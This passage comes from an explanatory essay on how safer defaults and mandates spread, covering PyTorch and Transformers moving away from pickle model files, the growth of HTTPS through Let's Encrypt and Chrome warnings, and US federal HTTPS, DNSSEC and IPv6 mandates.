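A safer default can have flaws of its own. In April 2025, researcher Ji'an Zhou disclosed that a malicious file could run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with the restriction on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Zhou wrote in the report, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, that PyTorch's documentation had treated this setting as safe, so people had relied on it to open files they didn't trust.

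PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw and made the restricted loader the default. People who had opted in to that loader earlier but had not updated were therefore less safe than they believed.

A second flaw affected the new default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) records that, before version 2.10, a malicious file could corrupt memory during a restricted load and possibly run code. OSV published the entry on 27 January 2026, almost a year after the default changed.

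By then, PyTorch's developers had become more cautious about what they promised. In October 2025 they added a list of limits to the documentation, and they now describe the restriction as narrowing the opportunities for attack. A malicious file may still crash the program or corrupt memory. It can also cause harm after loading, for example when a program uses positions stored in the file to decide where to write in memory.

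The new default still improves security despite these flaws. An attacker who once needed only a few lines of Python from any pickle tutorial now needs a flaw that PyTorch hasn't fixed or whose fix the victim hasn't installed. But the restricted loader still follows pickle's complicated instructions, while a safetensors file contains none, so the restriction is best seen as protection when loading old files that nobody has converted yet.

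### How Transformers removed the choice

Hugging Face tested Transformers' own models before changing the default. *Making sure we can use safetensors to serialize all the time*, an update from early 2023, extended the automatic tests and repaired model types that safetensors couldn't yet handle. One of its developers described the repair for BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, as a "weird solution right now". If Hugging Face had changed the default first, BLIP-2 users would have discovered the problem when they tried to save their models.

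In May 2023, after the security audit, Hugging Face made the safetensors library a required part of Transformers. In the discussion of that change, *Making safetensors a core dependency*, a reviewer noted that Transformers would still save models in PyTorch's format. Version 4.35 made safetensors the default format for saving that November. Users could still save with pickle by setting `safe_serialization=False`.

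On 26 January 2026, Transformers version 5 removed the `safe_serialization` setting. One program this broke was LlamaFactory, a popular tool for adapting language models. *The Breaking Change*, by alm0stsurely, describes how uploading an adapted model to Hugging Face failed because LlamaFactory still passed the setting. LlamaFactory set it to `True` by default, so its default was already the safe format.

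The removed setting caused an error partly because of another change in the same release. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5*, the upload function no longer accepts undocumented arguments. As alm0stsurely points out, Hugging Face could have kept the setting and ignored it, but it would then have had to maintain code that no longer did anything. A better compromise would have been to accept `True` silently for another year or so and reject only `False`, with a message explaining why.

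alm0stsurely repaired LlamaFactory by passing the setting only to versions of Transformers before 5. LlamaFactory also has an option to export in the old format, and with this repair the option has no effect on version 5. A user who selects it will get a safetensors file without being told, and may discover this only when an old program can't open the file.

Transformers version 5 should still load old pickle files, because Hugging Face removed only the option to save new ones. It reads them through PyTorch's restricted loader and requires PyTorch 2.6 or later, which excludes the versions with the critical flaw. In *model weight issue*, posted on the page of a model that has only pickle files, krupali4655 reported that loading stopped at 0% without an explanation, and blamed the security rule. The report mentions PyTorch 2.6, which the rule should allow, so the cause may be something else.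 If the rule does block a file, a clear message would save users from having to guess why it didn't load.

Users can also avoid a breaking change by not updating. Transformers 5, the first major release in five years, included dozens of other breaking changes, and Hugging Face advised people who needed certain removed features to stay on version 4. These people could keep saving pickle files. They also missed the fix for the Trainer flaw, which OSV lists only for version 5, although updating PyTorch to 2.6 would protect them. Maintainers who combine a security fix with unrelated breaking changes should therefore also release the fix for the old version.

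### A procedure for maintainers

1. Count what will break before announcing a date. Check a large sample of public files against the new rule without loading them, and weight the results by downloads. Group the failures by cause, because a few additions to the approved list may prevent many of them. PyTorch's TorchFix tool can find the places in a program that don't set `weights_only` explicitly and so depend on the default.

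2. Warn for a stated period, and put the version and date of the change in the warning. Six months, as PyTorch gave, is short for a company that updates once a year, since it may go straight from a version without the warning to one with the new default. The person who sees the warning may also be using somebody else's library and be unable to change it. Contact the developers of the most popular libraries directly and, if possible, send them a finished repair.

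3. Make the narrow exception easier than the full opt-out. The error message should list every name the file needs, not just the first, and give a line of code that the user can copy to approve them. Put the full opt-out in the documentation and leave it out of the message. For whole model objects, where a narrow exception is hard to write, offer a tool that extracts the numbers on an isolated machine and saves them in the safer format.

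4. Measure the opt-outs. Search public code every few months for the setting that restores the old behaviour, and start with libraries, because one line in a popular library can affect millions of loads. If the number is rising, the exception in step 3 is probably still too hard to use. Public code doesn't show what companies do internally, so ask some large users to run the same search.

5. Remove the old path once the remaining opt-outs are few and their owners have an alternative. Stop creating unsafe files first, and stop reading them later. Keep accepting the old setting when it asks for the safe behaviour, so that careful users don't get an error. People will still find old files years afterwards, so keep the isolated conversion tool available.

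## How to make the unsafe option cost more: HTTPS

PyTorch's developers could change a default for everyone who updated the library. Nobody could do that for the web, because each site's owner has to set up HTTPS or find a host that will. Instead, search engines, browser makers and a new certificate provider increased the benefits of switching and the drawbacks of waiting. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chrome users loaded only 30–45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015, two decades after Netscape introduced it, and 95–99% by about 2020.

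### Why most of the web stayed unencrypted

Certificates were expensive. Aas, Barnes and colleagues found in *Let's Encrypt* that in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year to cover one web address and $766 to cover all of a site's subdomains. The company StartCom had given away certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them, which became a problem in 2014 when a flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to cancel theirs.

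Installing a certificate was also tedious. The owner had to create a secret key, send a request, prove control of the address, wait for an answer and edit the server's settings. Even when the seller answered immediately, this often took more than an hour, and the owner had to repeat it every year or so. About a fifth of certificates expired before anyone renewed them. Browsers warned visitors about an expired certificate but not about a site that had never tried HTTPS, so a forgetful owner could be better off with plain HTTP.

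Some site owners feared that encryption would slow their servers or require special hardware. By the mid-2010s this fear was mostly out of date. *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* (2017) quotes Doug Beaver of Facebook, who said that ordinary processors could handle the company's heavy HTTPS traffic.

Content from other companies was a harder problem. If an encrypted page loads a script over HTTP, an attacker can alter the script and take over the page. Browsers therefore block such scripts, which can break the site. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, reports that the Washington Post's home page sent 262 requests to 41 sources. A newspaper like this couldn't switch until its advertisers and other suppliers supported HTTPS too.

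Site owners also worried about losing advertising income or their place in search results. Chromium Blog's *Here’s to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016) gave examples of sites that had moved to HTTPS without losing either, including the retailer Wayfair and the Washington Post. Google chose the examples, so they show that this was possible but not how often it happened.

### Free certificates that renew themselves

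Let's Encrypt removed both the price and most of the work. A program on the owner's server gets the certificate in four steps:

1. It asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for, say, example.com.
2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random piece of text.
3. The program puts this text in a file at an agreed address on example.com.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the text matches, whoever made the request controls the site, so Let's Encrypt issues the certificate.

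A Let's Encrypt certificate lasts only 90 days. Few people want to renew one by hand four times a year, so the short lifetime encourages owners to let software do it. Automation also keeps Let's Encrypt cheap to run. The non-profit behind it spent about $3 million in 2018, and its valid certificates covered 155 million web addresses in January 2019, which works out to about two cents per address.

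Existing browsers accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates from the first day because IdenTrust, an established certificate company, vouched for them. Site owners could therefore use the certificates without waiting for browser makers to change anything. DANE, a 2012 standard that could also have let sites prove their identity for free, needed new browser features, and browser makers and site owners each waited for the other to adopt it.

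About 200 hosting companies then built Let's Encrypt into their services, which made the choice for many site owners. One of these companies, Unified Layer, accounted for 27% of the reachable addresses with Let's Encrypt certificates. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) found that Let's Encrypt was already reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year.

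The number of certificates issued can overstate adoption. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54% of the domains that had obtained a certificate were using it.

### Search ranking, withheld features and warnings

In August 2014, Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results. It called this "a very lightweight signal", so site owners could expect only a small gain. But the change gave owners who cared about search traffic a reason to adopt HTTPS, even if they had never thought about eavesdroppers.

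Browser makers also reserved some features for encrypted pages. In April 2016, Chrome stopped sharing a visitor's location with HTTP pages. Service workers, which let a site work without a connection, and website notifications also required HTTPS. The restrictions had a security reason, since without HTTPS an attacker on a café's network could pose as a trusted site and receive the visitor's location. They pressured developers who wanted these features but did not affect the owners of simple text pages.

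Chrome's warnings eventually reached every owner. Google announced them in 2016 and widened them in stages:

| Date | What Chrome does on HTTP sites |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Shows "Not secure" on pages that ask for passwords or card numbers |
| By October 2017 | Also shows it when a visitor types anything, and on all pages in private browsing mode |
| July 2018 | Shows it on every HTTP page |
| 2022 | Asks before opening an HTTP site, if the user has turned this on |
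| September 2026 | Asks all users before opening a public HTTP site, unless they turn it off |

*Say "yes" to HTTPS* (Schechter, 2017) explains that Google wanted the label to inform visitors and motivate site owners to switch. Like the forum owner in the earlier example, site owners might now lose visitors if they waited. Google first labeled password pages, where an eavesdropper could do the most harm. DigitalOcean, a hosting company, called Chrome the first major browser to label every HTTP page.

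### What the adoption figures measure

In November 2016, Google reported that desktop Chrome users loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS and spent two-thirds of their time on such pages. These figures are a poor measure of how many websites had switched, because a few large sites receive so many of the visits. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) found that 20 domains accounted for about 85% of the encrypted data on one internet provider's network in 2016, while only about 13% of domains there had adopted HTTPS even partly.

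Even the share of page loads that use HTTPS depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search for cats on Google, which uses HTTPS, and open the same nine HTTP results. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads (10%) is encrypted. Bob goes back to Google after each result, which reloads the search page, so about half of his page loads are encrypted.

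The researchers therefore used several measures. The strict one counts only newly loaded pages. The extended one also counts changes within a page, as when someone clicks on a friend's name on Facebook. A third measures how long people look at encrypted pages. These were the results in Chrome in February 2017:

| Country | Windows, strict | Windows, extended | Windows, time | Android, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
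| United States | 63% | 77% | 76% | 57% |
| India | 58% | 74% | 70% | 54% |
| Germany | 56% | 71% | 68% | 52% |
| Japan | 36% | 55% | 52% | 26% |
| South Korea | 29% | 44% | 44% | 34% |

Japan and South Korea lagged far behind in HTTPS use, but poorer countries in general did not. India was slightly ahead of Germany on every measure. Android phones also lagged, probably because people used apps for Facebook and Google Search and used the browser for smaller sites that had not switched to HTTPS.

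Small sites were furthest behind. Of 100 leading sites not owned by Google, 44 used HTTPS by default in February 2017, meaning they sent visitors to the encrypted version automatically. Among the million most popular sites, 40% offered HTTPS but only 10% used it by default.

Schechter reports that between autumn 2016 and autumn 2017, the encrypted share of Chrome's traffic on Android rose from 42% to 64%, and the number of top-100 sites using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 71. In Japan, the encrypted share on Windows rose from 31% to 55% after Yahoo Japan, Rakuten and other large sites made progress in switching, so a few companies can account for much of a national figure. By 2018, according to the software company Zight, the share on Android had reached 76%, and 83 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default.

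### The last few percent

Growth has largely stopped since about 2020. Much of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as the page for changing a home router's settings. Thompson and colleagues give the encrypted share of page loads in 2025 with and without them:

| System | All sites | Public sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 84% | nearly 97% |
| Windows | 95% | 98% |
| Mac and Android | not given | over 99% |

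A router can't get an ordinary certificate for its local address. Millions of homes have a device at 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can say who owns that address. Some manufacturers work around this. The German company AVM, for example, gives each of its home routers a name under myfritz.net, and the router gets a Let's Encrypt certificate for that name.

Some public sites also stayed on HTTP because they had to communicate with private devices. For example, a manufacturer may run a public page that helps customers set up a device at home. If that page used HTTPS, the browser would block its unencrypted messages to the device. Chrome now lets an HTTPS page send these messages if the user agrees, so the manufacturer can switch the page to HTTPS.

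Owners of other public sites have no such excuse. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and found that many had never given switching any attention, though it was not especially hard. Many used HTTP only briefly, to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page. The "Not secure" label never appeared during the redirect, so neither visitors nor owners had a reason to notice. An attacker could still intercept the first request and send the visitor somewhere else.

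Google's *HTTPS encryption on the web* lists other obstacles, including countries and organisations that block or degrade encrypted traffic, and old devices that can't support modern encryption.

### Asking before opening an unencrypted site

On 21 October 2026, Google announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission before opening a public site over HTTP. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people often overlook the "Not secure" label, which appears only after the browser has connected. The prompt lets users stop before the browser connects.

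The change had reached users a month earlier, when Chrome 154 came out on 22 September with the prompt on by default, according to 窓の杜's Japanese news report *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026).

The same setting had been optional for four years. Google tested it on a small share of users in 2025, and earlier in 2026 turned it on for the more than one billion people using Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode. These stages resemble the ones library maintainers use, but with a long wait between the first and the last.

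Waiting until few pages used HTTP made the prompt much less annoying. In 2015, about 60% of page loads used HTTP. With a prompt before each of those, someone who opened 100 pages a day would have seen 60 prompts a day and soon clicked through them without reading. With HTTP at 2% of page loads, they would see two a day. Chrome reduces this further by remembering the user's permission for a site until two weeks pass without a visit. It also doesn't show the prompt for private addresses, whose owners mostly can't get a certificate.

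*Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes early Google figures showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no prompt in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. These figures measure the burden on users, not how many site owners have switched to HTTPS in response.

Owners whose sites already use HTTPS may still need to make changes. Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning* also covers sites that visitors reach through an HTTP redirect, so an old HTTP link in a newsletter could trigger the warning even if it leads to an HTTPS page.

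### Which pressure made owners switch

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, and Chrome's first warnings appeared about a year later. Over the same period, hosts were adding automatic HTTPS, browsers were withholding features from HTTP sites, and the US government was moving its own sites to HTTPS. Public concern about surveillance had also grown. We have to compare different kinds of site to tell these causes apart.

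Free certificates can't explain much of the rise in HTTPS among the largest sites, which could easily afford $178. According to Aas and colleagues, no site in the Alexa top 100 had a Let's Encrypt certificate until about 2019. Felt and colleagues attribute the 2016 growth among large sites to public demand and the features that required HTTPS. On Google's own list of 100 sites, the number using HTTPS rose by 27 in the eight months after February 2017, compared with 13 in the eight months before October 2016. The faster growth fits the timing of the warnings, but large migrations take months, so many of these sites must have started before the first warning appeared.

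Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. From their counts of sites without HTTPS, we can calculate the share of the remaining sites that switched each month:

monthly rate = 1 − (number at end / number at start)^(1 / months)

| Period | Without HTTPS at start | At end | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to January 2016 | 62,142 | 56,280 | 2.4% |
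| January 2016 to February 2017 | 56,280 | 48,511 | 1.1% |
| February 2017 to January 2018 | 48,511 | 30,115 | 4.2% |
| January 2018 to January 2019 | 30,115 | 20,362 | 3.2% |

The rate was lowest in the first full year of free certificates and almost four times as high in the year after the warnings began, which suggests that the warnings mattered. But the rate was also fairly high in late 2015, before any warnings and when almost none of these sites used Let's Encrypt, so something else could have caused the later rise too. Hosts may also have needed a year to build in the free certificates.

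In the same data, Let's Encrypt accounts for at most 72% of the fall in sites without HTTPS. The number of those sites fell by 41,780, and 30,229 sites were using Let's Encrypt at the end, not all of them necessarily new to HTTPS. The true share is probably much lower, because Aas and colleagues report that 75% of the long-popular sites using Let's Encrypt had previously had a certificate from another issuer. That would reduce the share to 18%, though they base the 75% on a count of 94,000 sites, which doesn't match the 30,229. Both figures describe popular sites, and Let's Encrypt probably mattered more for small ones. Other companies also gave away certificates, including Cloudflare from late 2014, so free certificates in general had a larger effect than Let's Encrypt alone.

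Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, compared sites at a single time, August 2017. Every owner then faced the same Chrome warnings, and Let's Encrypt was free to all, so neither can directly explain differences between hosts. The researchers also opened accounts with eight popular hosts to see how a customer would get HTTPS. These are some of their results for sites outside the top 10,000:

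| Host | How customers got HTTPS | Sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Free and automatic | 80.6% |
| DigitalOcean | Customers set it up themselves | 50.7% |
| OVH | Free and automatic for new sites | 49.2% |
| GoDaddy | Mostly for an extra fee | 23.8% |
| Owner's own servers | Owners set it up themselves | 25.4% |

Site age and server software made little difference. The gap between Cloudflare and GoDaddy suggests that a host's price and default matter a lot. Still, OVH did no better than DigitalOcean, whose customers had to set up HTTPS themselves. DigitalOcean rents out bare servers, so its customers are probably more skilled. OVH's default applied only to new sites, and it may also have had many old ones. The comparison can't prove that the host caused the difference, because site owners who care about security may choose Cloudflare.

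*Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2019) is the closest thing to a proper experiment. It covered sites that already had HTTPS but had set it up badly, and compared a random selection of owners who were sent messages with owners who were not. For some kinds of fault, the messages made a repair 25–56% more likely within eight weeks. But few owners would have made repairs without a message, so only about 10% did so because of one. Changing the wording or translating it made no detectable difference. Telling owners about a problem helps a little, but the later success of HTTPS probably needed more than that.

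None of these studies isolates the effect of Chrome's warnings, because every HTTP site of the same kind got them at the same time. The warnings and free certificates also depended on each other, so even perfect data couldn't neatly divide the credit between them. Google could hardly have put a warning on every small blog if a certificate had still cost $178 a year, and some hosts may have added free certificates because customers complained about the warnings.

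### Applying the same pressures to model files

Hugging Face could use a similar sequence against pickle. Its free converter already gives most owners a way to respond to a warning, as Let's Encrypt did for websites. Hugging Face could start by labeling popular repositories that offer only pickle files, then add a prompt before downloads once few such repositories remain. In March 2025, 21% of popular repositories offered only pickle files, so showing everyone the prompt right away would probably have taught people to ignore it.

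Some models can't easily move to safetensors, just as a router can't get an ordinary certificate. Hugging Face should exempt these models at first, or offer their owners another remedy, because a warning that the owner can't remove only teaches users to click through it.

Hugging Face could also learn more from its warning than Google did if it labelled a random half of the pickle-only repositories for three months. If 12% of owners in the labelled half converted their models and 4% in the other half did, the label would have raised the conversion rate by about 8 percentage points. The test should randomize repositories rather than users because Hugging Face wants to change the owners' behaviour, and if only some users saw the label, every owner would still lose some visitors.

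## What mandates add

Browser warnings let site owners stay on HTTP if they accepted losing some visitors. A mandate formally removes that choice, but its effect depends on what the issuer can withhold from those who ignore it. A government can order its own agencies to comply, though it will rarely take an agency's website offline for missing a deadline. It can also ban the sale of a supplier's unsafe products. A browser maker can block visitors from a site without needing a law.

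### The 2015 order for federal websites

In June 2015, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered federal agencies to move all their public websites to HTTPS by 31 December 2016. New sites had to comply from launch. OMB's *The HTTPS-Only Standard* also required HSTS, a setting that makes a visitor's browser use only HTTPS for the site in future. Agencies were to start with busy sites and those that handle personal data, and a public dashboard called Pulse showed each agency's progress.

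*Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) covers about 1,000 main domains in the executive branch. It comes from 18F, a digital services team in the General Services Administration, the agency that ran the .gov registry. In 18 months, the share of these domains using HTTPS rose from about 30% to 75%, and the share with HSTS rose from 2% to 43%. The 26,000 subdomains that 18F could find did worse, partly because many were abandoned or used only for testing. GCN (2017), a government technology magazine, reported that 31% of the roughly 1,200 domains on the dashboard had not finished.

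So the order missed its target, but federal sites still moved much faster than other sites. We can compare them using the monthly rate from the previous section, which is the share of the remaining HTTP sites that switch each month. For the federal domains it is:

1 − (25 / 70)^(1/18) ≈ 5.6%

For the long-popular sites that Aas and colleagues followed, the rate between September 2015 and February 2017 was about 1.4%, a quarter as high. But the two groups differ, and agencies may have closed some neglected sites, which would raise the percentage without anybody installing HTTPS. 18F also worked on the policy and had an interest in its success. But 18F recorded a sharp rise in December 2016, just before the deadline, which a general trend towards HTTPS wouldn't explain.

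GSA (2017) announced a stronger measure for new executive-branch domains. It would add each one to a list, built into browsers, of sites that must be opened only over HTTPS. If an agency forgot to set up HTTPS, its new site wouldn't open in a modern browser. Existing domains needed another order, CISA's *BOD 18-01* of October 2017, which told agencies to make more progress on HTTPS and added requirements for email.

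### Rules for software suppliers

Governments have less control over the companies that sell software. In October 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published guidance for suppliers of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. They called it "dangerous" to start a new product line in a memory-unsafe language such as C when a memory-safe one is readily available, or to have no published memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026 for existing products written in memory-unsafe languages.

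CISA (2025) described the guidance as voluntary when it released an updated version, so a supplier that ignored the date broke no rule. There seems to be no public count of how many suppliers published a roadmap, and even a complete count would not measure how much unsafe code they had replaced.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets binding rules for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are already using, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The remaining duties, including security assessments of new products, begin on 11 December 2027 (Skadden's *Get Ready*, 2026).

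Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains that national authorities will enforce the Act and that products will carry the CE mark to show they meet EU rules. Some products important for security may need an outside assessor's approval before sale.

The Act mainly affects new products. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that products placed on the market before the 2027 date are generally exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them. A router bought in 2026 can therefore stay in use for years without meeting the new security requirements. The reporting duty does cover old products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports, but manufacturers don't have to search them for flaws.

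It is too early to measure compliance with the product rules, but awareness was poor a few months before the reporting duty began. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security products, so it has a reason to stress how unprepared companies are.

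### Chrome's certificate deadline

Google gave much less notice. On 3 December 2026, its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256, from 15 March 2027.

A certificate authority, such as Let's Encrypt, signs each certificate with a secret key, and a second authority key usually certifies the first, so a browser checks a chain of signatures. If any authority key in a site's chain is P-256, Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that Google worries that quantum computers could one day forge such signatures.

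The notice period is 102 days, compared with 18 months for the federal order. The shorter period may be enough, mainly because few organisations have to act first. Google has already contacted every authority with affected keys, and replacements exist. According to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026), Let's Encrypt's elliptic-curve authority keys are already longer, at 384 bits, and Google's own certificate authority now recommends certificates based on RSA, an older method.

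Site owners only have to install a new certificate, without changing their pages. Many won't notice, because software renews their certificates. A 90-day certificate issued on the day of the announcement expires on 3 March, 12 days before the deadline. Chrome will accept the renewed certificate if the authority has changed its keys by then. Owners who install longer-lasting certificates by hand are more likely to miss the deadline.

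Google also urged server owners to replace their P-256 keys and adopt a quantum-resistant way of agreeing on encryption keys, but it set no deadline for either. These changes would involve far more people than the authorities' keys do, and a warning on every server that hadn't made them could affect a large part of the web.

### Two federal mandates that missed their deadlines

The US government had already tried to require a different protection, DNSSEC, for its websites. When someone types nasa.gov, their computer looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). An attacker who can forge the response can send them to a fake site. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the responses so that the computer, or the internet provider looking up the address for it, can detect a forgery.

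OMB (2008) told agencies to sign all their .gov domains by December 2009 and said it would track their progress through annual security reports. A study of 360 agencies by Secure64, a DNS supplier, found that only 20% had done so, according to The Register's *80% of fed sites miss DNS Security deadline* (2010).

Progress then stalled. In July 2011, Lee Ellis, who managed .gov at GSA, said that the share of signed domains had been 50% for a year (Route Fifty, *Government's 'orphan websites' could be stalling .gov security*, 2011). A month later, Nextgov's *Most federal websites fail to install add-ons for thwarting site redirects* (2011), citing a GSA official, put the share of federal websites at 23%. The two figures presumably count different things, but both show that agencies were far from full compliance a year and a half after the mandate's deadline.

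Rose (2012), in *Progress of DNS Security Deployment in the Federal Government*, gives several reasons. Agencies ran their DNS independently, some with their own staff and others through hosting companies, so no single set of instructions suited them all. The most common DNS server software had DNSSEC turned off by default. Administrators had to keep renewing the signatures and tell the .gov registry whenever they changed a key. Many did this by hand, and errors rose during the holidays when they were away. Another reason, according to Ellis, was that nobody had enforced the mandate very strictly.

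An agency also gained little by complying, because hardly anyone checked the signatures. In 2012, Comcast was the only major US internet provider that checked them for all its customers. When NASA made an error while changing a key that January, Comcast's checks kept its customers from reaching nasa.gov, which wouldn't have happened if the domain had been unsigned.

Signing sped up after April 2011, when a group of federal specialists began offering training and advice. A few weeks later, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started scanning the domains. It sent weekly reports to administrators and monthly ones to the agencies' heads of technology. By March 2012, 54% of federal domains were signed. The errors Rose counted in one spring month fell from 72 in 2011 to 15 in 2012. Training and monitoring started almost together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

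DNSSEC did eventually spread among federal websites. ITIF's *A Closer Look at DNSSEC on U.S. Government Websites* (2017) describes a test the think tank ran that year on the most popular ones, and ExecutiveGov reports that only 10% lacked DNSSEC. Adoption was probably lower among less popular sites.

The IPv6 mandate went worse. IPv6 is a newer system of internet addresses, needed because the older one, IPv4, has too few. A 2010 memo gave agencies until September 2012 to support IPv6 on their public services, and most were late. In an undated count in Computerwoche's *The sorry state of federal IPv6 support*, 10 of 1,565 federal domains supported it for DNS, email and web. A Defense Department engineer quoted there said IPv6 was ready to use, so immature technology was probably not the main obstacle.

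On 26 February 2012, the Department of Commerce had working DNSSEC on 108 of its 131 domains and complete IPv6 support on 3, according to NIST's *Estimating IPv6 & DNSSEC External Service Deployment Status*. The DNSSEC deadline had passed two years earlier, while the IPv6 deadline was seven months away. But agencies also had little reason to hurry with IPv6, since visitors could still reach their sites through IPv4.

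### Three conditions for a mandate to work

These cases suggest that a mandate works best when outsiders can check compliance, complying is cheap, and someone can shut out those who don't comply.

| Mandate | Can an outsider check? | Is there a cheap way to comply? | Who is shut out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal HTTPS | Yes | Yes, free certificates | New domains without HTTPS, from 2017 | 30% to 75% in 18 months |
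| DNSSEC | Yes | Not at first | Nobody for failing to sign | 54% after more than two years' delay |
| IPv6 | Yes | Unclear | Nobody | Under 1% in an early count |
| Memory-safety roadmaps | Only whether a plan exists | Yes for the plan, no for the code | Nobody | No known count |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Partly | Depends on the product | Products that fail, from December 2027 | Too early |
| Chrome's certificate rule | Yes | Yes, a new certificate | Sites with affected chains, from March 2027 | Too early |

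Agencies missed the deadlines for both DNSSEC and IPv6, even though anybody could test a domain for either and the US standards agency NIST did so regularly. Being able to check compliance is therefore not enough. DHS seems to have helped more by sending the results to the people responsible.

Inspectors at the Interior Department came close to testing this condition directly. DOI OIG's *Department of the Interior Generally Complied with Email and Web Security Mandates* found that 92% of the department websites they tested met the web security requirements. The inspectors also found 357 public sites that the Pulse dashboard couldn't scan, for example because they had no domain name, and only 48% of those complied. The dashboard may not explain the whole gap, because the sites it missed may also have been older or less important. But the department had no full list of its sites, so it was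 unlikely to fix the ones it didn't know about.

Ease of compliance probably explains much of the difference between HTTPS and DNSSEC. OMB issued both orders to the same agencies, and neither set a penalty. By late 2016, an agency could get a free certificate that renewed itself, whereas in 2009 many administrators had to maintain DNSSEC signatures by hand. Ease of compliance can't explain the whole difference, because the HTTPS order also had a public dashboard from the start and came as the rest of the web was moving to HTTPS.

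There is less evidence about the effect of blocking those who don't comply. Federal HTTPS reached 75% before any browser blocked or even labelled a site that lacked it, so most agencies evidently didn't need the threat. It may matter more for the remaining 25%, and for companies that the White House can't direct. Chrome's deadline will be a better test. Six cases are also too few to prove a general rule, particularly since it is easy to find conditions that fit known results.

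### Compliance on paper, and methods fixed too early

Critics of mandates can argue that organisations will do just enough to pass an inspection, and the DNSSEC mandate offers some evidence for this. Rose (2012) reports, in slides for a talk on the mandate, that more than 10% of signed domains had errors at first. The agencies running them could count themselves as compliant, but a provider that checked signatures would have rejected their answers. Rose warns that a rushed deployment can be worse than none.

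Self-reporting makes this problem harder to spot. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined five cybersecurity directives from DHS. For three, CISA relied on what agencies told it, partly because it couldn't scan inside their networks. GAO accepted that CISA couldn't check everything, but recommended a strategy for verifying selected reports. If agencies know that any report might be checked, filing a false one becomes riskier, even though most won't be.

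A low pass rate can also make a mandate look less successful than it is. In May 2019, each requirement of the 2017 web and email directive was between 83% and 99% complete, but only 7% of agencies had met every requirement on every domain. Suppose an agency has ten domains, nine requirements apply to each, and every check has a 97% chance of passing. The chance that the agency passes all 90 is:

0.97⁹⁰ ≈ 0.06

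An agency that does almost everything right will usually fail a test that allows no mistakes. Someone judging a mandate should also check compliance with each requirement, and do so repeatedly, because three agencies that met every requirement in October 2018 no longer did in May 2019.

The other common objection is that a mandate can commit everyone to a method that soon becomes outdated. OMB tried to avoid this by telling agencies to set up HTTPS so that they could quickly change certificates and encryption methods. Two years later, DHS ordered them to turn off several old methods. But more than 50 agencies used email suppliers that didn't let customers disable one of these methods, 3DES, and DHS had to grant a temporary exception seven months after the deadline. GSA officials told GAO that CISA hadn't discussed supplier problems with them before issuing the directive.

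DNSSEC is a stronger example of a mandate that came too early, since agencies had to sign their domains when almost nobody was checking signatures. But providers had little reason to check them while few domains were signed, and a government is well placed to go first. It is unknown whether federal signatures persuaded any provider to start checking. Agencies needed HTTPS anyway, because DNSSEC protects the address lookup but not the connection that follows.

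Google reduced the risk of choosing the wrong replacement by banning one type of key and allowing several others. None of these is the long-term solution to the threat from quantum computers, so Google also plans to support a new format called Merkle Tree Certificates, which it expects certificate authorities to offer in early 2027. Some owners will therefore have to change certificates twice, but with automatic renewal the second change should take little effort.

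The Cyber Resilience Act leaves manufacturers even more choice, because it sets security requirements without specifying a programming language. Such a rule is less likely to become outdated but harder to enforce. An assessor has to examine a product and judge whether its design is secure enough, whereas a scanner can test thousands of websites for HTTPS in a day.

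## How to forecast the speed of adoption

Adoption of HTTPS, DNSSEC and IPv6 took longer than the federal deadlines allowed. In *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (2017), a document from the board that oversees the internet's technical standards, Thaler warned that timelines for such changes are "notoriously difficult to predict". The document suggests that planners state the conditions for starting each stage, which is often more useful than giving a date. But someone deciding whether to wait for a safer option or push for it still needs a rough date and an idea of how wrong it could be.

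### What the theories predict

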